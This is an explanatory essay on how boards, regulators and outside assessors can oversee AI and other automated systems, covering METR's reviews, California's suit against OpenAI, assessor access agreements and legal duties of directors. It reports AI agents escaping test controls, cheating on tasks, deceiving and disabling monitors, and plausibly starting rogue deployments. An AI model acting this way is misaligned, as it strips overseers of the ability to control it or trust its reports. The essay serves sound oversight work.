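Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to additional non-public material, and found in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, which the public could see only in summary, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Any director can understand METR's verdict, and it came from people who had seen more than she could and had not written the report. The verdict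 doesn't mean that the risk was high.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

Some public assurances are too broad to test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". An investigator could not disprove that with any log, but could use a company's records to check a more specific claim, such as that its staff watch every dangerous test.

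California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of making false claims of the second sort. He sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that OpenAI built models that cheated on tasks and tried to deceive their monitors. No court has ruled on these allegations.

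OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published its own technical report and an independent one.

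According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The company reported these cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on other organisations. A board should have asked about the cases long before a prosecutor did. A director could have requested a list showing when each one happened, what the agents did, and who decided to continue testing. This list would have been OpenAI's equivalent of Fujitsu's known error log. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has still not answered his detailed questions about the cases.

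A leader without technical training could also have asked whether OpenAI's monitors were switched on. These monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which the model works through a problem, and look for signs of misbehaviour. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's change of corporate structure, points out that the company later acknowledged the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, this will be awkward to explain, though the company may argue that other controls were running.

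### One model, three scores

METR's best-known score is the *time horizon*. Its researchers collect software tasks, measure how long skilled people take to do them, and record which ones a model completes. A model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. One can write the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours as

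P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2. The researchers choose the values of *h* and *k* that best fit the results.

The method requires someone to decide what counts as success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

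| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards the five cases. With *k* equal to 1, the formula converts these rates to time horizons of 4 hours, about 37 hours and about 11 hours, even though the model did the same things in each case.

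Counting cheating as failure measures what the model did within the rules, but may understate its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cases produces the middle figure, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That is why the interval for this figure runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

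A director who heard only "11 hours" would imagine software that can handle about a day and a half of work, while one who heard only "270 hours" would imagine nearly seven weeks. Both would have missed that METR considered none of the three figures robust, and that the model often cheated, which was probably the most useful finding for a company planning to use it. A leader who receives such a score should ask what the testers counted as success and how much the score would change under a different definition.

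METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so its independent assessment depended partly on data from the company it was assessing.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported fairly blatant cheating, because this suggested the company would probably catch more dangerous behaviour too. But METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If the number of incidents fell from 80 to five, a board couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a test before release does not provide.

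### Committees, auditors and deadlines

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump, often called the White House Accord. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems, let outsiders assess the models, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement.

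CNA (2026) reported that officials and the companies set dates on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, each is to have set minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

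Dates make it easier for the public to notice a broken promise. But a company could meet every date with an auditor who reads only its policies, much as Deloitte reviewed documents about Horizon's controls without testing the system. The committee may have little to discuss in January, since the company may have hired the auditor only a month earlier. It could use that first meeting to decide what the auditor must see and to insist on receiving the findings directly, before managers edit them.

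OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. The committee is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which kept some control when the business became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted.

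The Not For Private Gain coalition doubts that the committee has enough help. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support their oversight. Except for Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board when the coalition published its report. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face incident. The coalition is a critic and relies on what OpenAI has disclosed, so the committee may have more support than outsiders can see. Still, even with Kolter's expertise, the committee can't assess an incident that nobody reports to it, and its power to stop a release is of little use if it learns of a problem too late.

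A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has an obvious reason to promise less. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls that document a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in the older document to working with third parties on evaluations, but in the newer one it writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition doesn't prove that the law caused the change. Lawmakers can reduce the problem of weaker promises by setting minimum duties themselves.

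### How far inside the assessors got

Apollo Research argues that an independent assessor can examine a developer's sensitive internal information and report only the conclusion. The public would learn whether a safety claim held up without revealing anything useful to competitors. Leaders could read a plain summary by someone who had inspected the implementation, which would combine the methods that both sides prefer. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit if the idea spread, but the arrangement does address the conflict between secrecy and outside checking. How well it works depends on what the assessor may see and publish.

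METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the broadest outside assessment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it.

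The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. But each company could redact its own information. Each could also withdraw at any time before approving its disclosures, for example if it disliked where the assessment was heading, and METR would not reveal that it had left. All four stayed, but a leader reading a future report of this kind should ask which companies, if any, withdrew.

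METR then did shorter, narrower work in OpenAI's offices. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw they found that affected the safeguards it was using, though neither nonprofit has verified this.

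After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. Near the top of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Any assessor could include a statement like this for directors to look for.

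On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

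| Assessment | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | 16 February to 16 March | Internal models with raw chains of thought; company information | No company veto; companies could redact their own information |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Broad summary; assessors could not disclose redactions |
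| Investigation after the Hugging Face incident | Six days | On-site work at OpenAI | Full report with a statement on redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

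In its new work at OpenAI, METR will sample saved versions of the model from the training run, along with its outputs and monitoring records. METR will set its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

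According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, "based on what each evaluation needs". However, OpenAI's more detailed descriptions of what METR, Apollo and Transluce will get don't mention source code. The model and its training records may be more useful than the code for studying how a model behaves. But an assessor checking whether the monitoring software would detect an escaped agent may well need to read that software, as the METR and Redwood researchers did in July.

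### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Critics say the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging service (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

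Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Fired employees may resent their former employer, but they know more than most outsiders about what its employees can see.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

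The critics are right that Transluce's access is not employee-like. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges this. OpenAI's better argument is that an assessor doesn't need to read everyone's messages to answer a specific question. Transluce can probably judge whether a test for deception is any good by studying the test, its results and the models. It can also ask for more as it goes, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

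A narrow scope does more damage when the assessors don't yet know what to look for. In the Robodebt case, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor could have explained the problem, but her superiors would hardly have put her on an approved list. An assessor bound by Apollo's terms could still have heard from her, but only after telling the department that she had been in touch, and some employees in her position would keep quiet as a result. Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip but also gives it some control over the most awkward evidence. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

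None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. A board needs to know that more than almost anything else, and an ordinary auditor could do much of the checking. For example, she could pick 50 dates on which a rule required someone to approve a test and ask to see each approval.

Anthropic has gone further on the same pledge. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction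 was justified.

METR is the only assessor with this access. Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. These terms come from Anthropic's own announcement. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The first few reports should show whether METR can publish freely in practice.

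### Who chooses, pays and limits the assessor

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in announcing the arrangement, compared it to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Banks can't choose or remove their examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there. According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks, but the same power could let a company reject someone who asks difficult questions.

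Payment is less of a problem than it might be, because some assessors don't take any from developers. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies have given it free access to models. It has other funding, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Commercial assessors may find it harder to turn down a developer's money. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and a consultancy may hope to sell the same client other services.

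Even an assessor that takes no money from a company depends on it for future access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Those omissions may have been good editing, but a reader can't tell whether METR would have applied the same standard to a company whose cooperation it didn't need.

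A government could choose the assessor instead of the company. It could keep a list of qualified assessors, assign one to each developer, and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. A company could then not punish a harsh report by hiring a gentler assessor the next year. Governments would need people who can recognise a competent assessor, and few organisations have experience of this work, so the list would be short at first. Until such a system exists, a board committee can do part of the job by choosing the assessor itself rather than leaving the choice to the managers under review. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the company's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes over access directly to that committee. This is probably the most useful clause in the agreement for anyone who has to oversee the company.

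The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems much better. The industry has an interest in keeping outsiders in a supporting role, but staffing numbers support its argument. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Global Security Mag published both comments in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Both men's firms sell security services and could gain if developers buy more testing, so a leader should judge Krell's claim on its merits. Six people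 could do useful work on a few well-chosen questions, but a leader would learn little from their report about the questions they didn't reach.

### When an AI writes the analysis

The investigators at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge that the volume of material meant they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be critical, but the warning comes from the investigators.

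Leaders increasingly receive AI-written summaries of documents that no person has read in full. These three investigators were experts in AI and knew the weaknesses of their tools, but still had to depend on them. A minister reading an AI-written briefing is less likely than they were to notice its problems, particularly because overconfident summaries read well.

A leader can have an assistant check the claims in a safety report. If the assistant traces 60 randomly chosen factual statements to their original documents and finds no errors, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to about 5% of the report's statements could still be wrong. The check takes perhaps a day and requires no programming.

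Missing details are much harder to find, because the assistant can't trace a statement that isn't there. He has to start from the original documents instead. Suppose an agent summarises 50,000 messages and leaves out the 50 that matter most. Those are one message in 1,000, so if the assistant reads 300 messages at random, the chance that he sees at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

He would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. It would be quicker to ask the people involved which events they would expect an honest account to include, then look for them in the summary. This is another reason assessors need to talk to staff.

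The original records may be unreliable too. Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to KSL. METR argued in October that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An election auditor can check paper ballots that the scanner can't alter, but someone investigating an AI agent usually has only electronic logs. Before relying on them, she should find out whether the agent could have changed or deleted them.

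## When oversight by non-specialists works

Someone investigating an AI agent may have the power to shut it down but no way of knowing whether its logs are genuine. Power and knowledge are two of the four requirements that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set for an effective overseer:

- *Causal power*. She can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
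- *Epistemic access*. She knows enough to notice a risk and choose an action that would reduce it, though she needn't know everything about the system.
- *Self-control*. She can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job in which so little happens that nobody could keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions*. She wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist might have all the power and knowledge needed to oversee university admissions, and use them to overrule the system whenever it ranked black applicants highly.

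According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A welfare officer whose screen omits half the file is therefore not responsible, which fits Elish's complaint that people take the blame for systems they can't control. But if the account is taken literally, a minister who never asked how a scheme worked isn't responsible either, because she also lacked epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal standard. Courts can avoid the problem by asking what a person ought to have known.

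The four requirements describe one person, but organisations usually divide the work. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. People in the *real-time* layer correct single outputs, those in the *systemic* layer monitor results in bulk, and those in the *compliance* layer enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for example, might respond to patients' reports by ordering a model to be retrained. A board rarely sees single cases, so it depends on people in the real-time layer to pass on what they notice.

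The framework also separates failures that can look alike from outside. Monitoring fails if the information isn't available, or if the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. Intervention fails if she lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no useful action is practical at the time. The Cabinet that approved Robodebt did not have the information about averaging, so a fuller written summary would have helped. It would not have helped the experts who had 15 seconds for each exam answer, because they had the information but too little time to use it, or the operators at Three Mile Island, who saw the warning light but misread it.

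Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form for recording who in an organisation watches for what and who can do something about it. When they tried the form on a hiring system, they noticed that two people formally shared the job of overseeing the system, so each might leave the work to the other. A director without technical training could spot that problem, but only if somebody had written the arrangement down.

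### Why a checklist and a test can disagree

A regulator or board that wants to know whether oversight works can use a checklist or run a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether anyone has told her about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In a test, the overseer monitors the system for a set period while researchers record whether she catches its errors and overrides them correctly.

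Suppose a lender's reviewer passes every item on an oversight checklist: she has finished her training, signed a form about automation bias and knows where the stop button is. The lender then puts 40 wrong decisions into her normal work, and she catches 12. Only this test measured how well she used what the lender had given her. An experienced reviewer with no certificate might fail the checklist but catch 36 of the 40.

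Tests are expensive, and the people who design them need experience of running experiments. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, and it's unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test after it updates the software or hires new staff. Tests also need agreed right answers, but fairness has several definitions that can't all be met at once, as Amsterdam found. Two researchers could therefore watch the same reviewer and disagree about whether she had stopped an unfair decision. Still, without any concrete standard, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

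Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but the lender's reviewer would not have been tested, because the checklist result was clear. A missing item is more informative than a ticked one, because an overseer with no means of stopping the system can't stop it, while one who has a stop button may never press it. Organisations should therefore use checklists to cheaply rule out arrangements that can't work, and test the rest wherever a mistake could deprive someone of income, freedom or health.

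### What the law expects of leaders

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

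Article 26 concerns the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article requires the deployer to inspect the code.

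Sterz and colleagues find three of their requirements in these articles but almost nothing about fitting intentions, although the Act's large fines give companies a reason to comply. They also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. An official who understood Robodebt's output as a sum that somebody owed could still have missed that the income figure fed into it was a yearly total. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers who control the input data to make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

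These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by amending the Act. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry.

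Company law has dealt with a similar question for much longer, because directors have always depended on accountants, lawyers and engineers. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside advisers, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise and the adviser was chosen with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest of these requirements.

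A director who relies on an engineer hired to examine a hiring system fits the section fairly well. One who relies on the vendor's sales brochure has a weaker case, since the company chose the vendor to supply a product, not impartial advice. The section also settles only whether the director is personally liable, so a board can follow it and still approve a system that harms thousands of people.

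In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia set out what directors can't leave to others. Centro, which owned shopping centres, had published accounts for 2007 that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion given after the end of the financial year. The judge, John Middleton, found that the seven directors who had approved the accounts had all broken the law, although he described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested that they had been dishonest.

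Middleton's reasoning depended on how easy the error was to see. A debt is "current", roughly, if the company has to repay it within 12 months. The directors knew about the loans and guarantees, or should have, so they only had to compare the accounts with what they already knew. Middleton accepted that directors can delegate bookkeeping and don't need unlimited knowledge. But they had to read and understand the accounts themselves, and a director who is not an auditor "should still have a questioning mind". The directors' lawyers argued that this standard would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight, but he was not persuaded. Mondaq's commentary, *"Landmark" Australian case finds the buck stops with the Board*, treats the judgment as a warning against relying uncritically on management or auditors.

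A leader can follow both Delaware's rule and the Centro judgment, though they come from different legal systems, by relying on experts for what she can't judge and checking the rest herself. No director could have found the function that discarded data in New York's DNA program by reading a summary of the program. But a director can notice that a vendor tested version 3 and is selling version 5, or that a report of few complaints doesn't match the number of complaint letters she has received. It is uncertain how far courts would extend the Centro judgment to AI, because it concerned financial statements, which the law requires directors to approve personally.

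### One expert on the committee

Boards often deal with a technical subject by adding a member who understands it. Under a law passed in 2002, American listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee, the board committee that oversees their accounts, includes a financial expert. Two studies from 2005 suggest that such experts help. In one, *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 companies that had corrected their published earnings with similar companies that had not. Corrections were less common where the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise. The independence of the board as a whole made no measurable difference.

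Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu studied share prices around 702 appointments to audit committees, in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*. Investors reacted favourably on average when the new member had accounting expertise, but not when the member's financial experience was more general. Neither study proves that the experts prevented errors. Well-run companies may find it easier to recruit experts, and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

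If the pattern holds for AI, a board should look for someone who has tested or audited models, since a former chief executive of a software company may resemble the directors with general financial experience. The benefit could be smaller for AI, because an accountant on an audit committee works with established accounting standards and licensed auditors, and AI auditing has little of either. Another risk is that the other directors will stop asking questions. Centro had an audit committee of three directors whose duties included overseeing the accounts, but that did not excuse the four directors who were not on it.

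### Seven conditions and nine attempts at oversight

The cases in the earlier sections suggest seven conditions that might separate successful oversight from failure:

- *Stopping rule*: someone decided in advance what result would end or block the system's use.
- *Outcome record*: the overseer had an independent record to use for an outcome check.
- *Free assessor*: someone examined the system whom its owner or maker did not control.
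- *Route to evidence*: the overseer could get from a summary to the material behind it, including code if necessary.
- *Complaints*: people who saw a problem had a way to report it to someone who could act.
- *Power and time*: the overseer could stop the system, or refuse its results, before the harm was done.
- *Knowledge*: the overseer knew enough, or had good enough advice, to recognise a reply that did not answer the question.

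"Unused" in the table means that the overseer had something, or could have had it by asking, but did not act on it.

| Overseer and system | Stopping rule | Outcome record | Free assessor | Route to evidence | Complaints | Power and time | Knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers, Robodebt | No | Unused | Partly | Unused | Unused | Yes | Unused | Missed the fault |
| Amsterdam's politicians, Smart Check | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ended the project |
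| New York City's regulator, hiring tools | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed most suspected violations |
| Courts before July 2016, DNA program | Partly | Partly | No | No | Unused | Yes | Partly | Missed the hidden function |
| Judge in *Johnson*, DNA program | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exposed the function |
| Post Office board, Horizon | No | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused | Yes | Unused | Missed the faults |
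| High Court in *Bates*, Horizon | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Established the faults |
| Georgia's officials, vote counting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confirmed the winners |
| OpenAI's safety committee, AI agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Too early to judge |

Another reader might grade several of these cases differently. The cases are also a poor sample, because Robodebt and Horizon became famous for failing badly, and nobody holds a public inquiry into a scorecard that works. The most useful comparisons are between two overseers of the same software. The Post Office's board and the High Court both dealt with Horizon, and the main difference was that the court could see Fujitsu's records and had experts to read them.

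Overseers seem to need both the power and the time to act on evidence. New York's regulator could fine an employer for failing to publish an audit, but could not stop it from using a tool with a terrible score. The High Court could establish what Horizon had done, but years too late for the people who had gone to prison. Power alone is clearly not enough, though, because Robodebt's ministers and the Post Office's board had it throughout and still failed to prevent the harm.

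Leaders also seem to need evidence that the organisation under scrutiny could not tailor to the inquiry. Amsterdam had investigators' findings on real applicants, the *Johnson* court had source code, the High Court had notes that engineers had written before anyone sued, and Georgia has paper ballots. A record of outcomes can therefore often replace access to other evidence, such as code, and vice versa. Georgia doesn't need the code because it has the ballots, but the defence in *Johnson* needed it because nobody could know for certain who had handled the gun. The most capable AI models are difficult to oversee because a leader often has neither a complete record of what they did nor a readable account of why.

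An independent assessor matters less when outcomes are well recorded. Amsterdam's own analysts produced the figures that led the city to end Smart Check, and Georgia's counties audit elections they ran themselves, using ballots chosen by public dice rolls. An assessor matters much more when a leader has only the maker's account, but independence doesn't help if the assessor can see only what the maker provides. For example, officials deceived the independent Ombudsman who examined Robodebt.

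Leaders can get most of the knowledge they need from others, as Amsterdam's council members did when they asked staff for a technical session, but they need their own habit of noticing when a question hasn't been answered. If a Post Office director had asked how many branches Horizon's bugs had affected and been told that there was no system-wide problem, he would have needed no expertise to see that this didn't answer his question and ask again.

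Stopping rules and complaints are valuable but seem easier to replace. In a court, the burden of proof largely replaces a stopping rule because it determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Regular testing can find many faults before anyone complains. However, complaints can reveal a kind of harm nobody thought to test for, and collecting them takes few resources, so a leader has little reason to do without them.

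The entries marked "Unused" are harder to explain with these seven conditions. Ministers and Post Office directors could have asked for the crucial documents, and several people had tried to warn them. They may have lacked the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require. Robodebt promised savings, and the Post Office was prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence, so an honest answer would have been expensive or embarrassing. In *Johnson* and *Bates*, the people with access to the evidence wanted to find a fault, as a losing candidate does after an election. A leader whose reputation depends on a system should make sure that someone with the opposite interest can examine it.

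Four of the cases fit the table badly:

- New York's regulator doesn't know which employers use the software, and none of the seven conditions helps an overseer who doesn't know that a system exists.
- Georgia's audits have confirmed every winner, so the case for them depends on the mathematics and not on a wrong result that they caught.
- Amsterdam's politicians made an informed decision, but it returned the work to caseworkers who were biased too, so residents may not have been better off.
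- OpenAI's committee has to prevent harm that may be rare and severe, and a quiet year would be weak evidence that it had succeeded.

### A hospital board and a one-page summary

Suppose the board of a hospital in the European Union is considering a model that sorts patients arriving at the emergency department into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. The vendor has supplied one page, which states that the model was 94% accurate on 20,000 patients and that a nurse always makes the final decision.

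The accuracy figure is nearly useless by itself. If 1,000 of those 20,000 patients needed a doctor at once, a model that told everybody to wait would be 95% accurate. A 94% score means 1,200 mistakes, and the board needs to know which kind they were:

| | Urgent patients told to wait | Other patients sent straight in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 40 | 1,160 | 94% |
| Another possible model | 400 | 800 | 94% |

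Before it decides anything, the board asks the vendor and its own staff for:

1. the number of mistakes of each kind, separately for children, older people and patients who don't speak the local language;
2. the version that the vendor tested, every change since then, and a list of known faults;
3. the model's inputs, and what it does when one of them is missing;
4. a three-month trial in which the model runs on the hospital's own patients but the nurses can't see its output;
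5. the name of the person who can switch it off at three in the morning, and the procedure that staff would follow without it;
6. a contract that lets an engineer of the hospital's choosing inspect the code, model, data and settings, and that requires notice of every update;
7. a way for nurses and patients to report problems to the hospital without going through the vendor.

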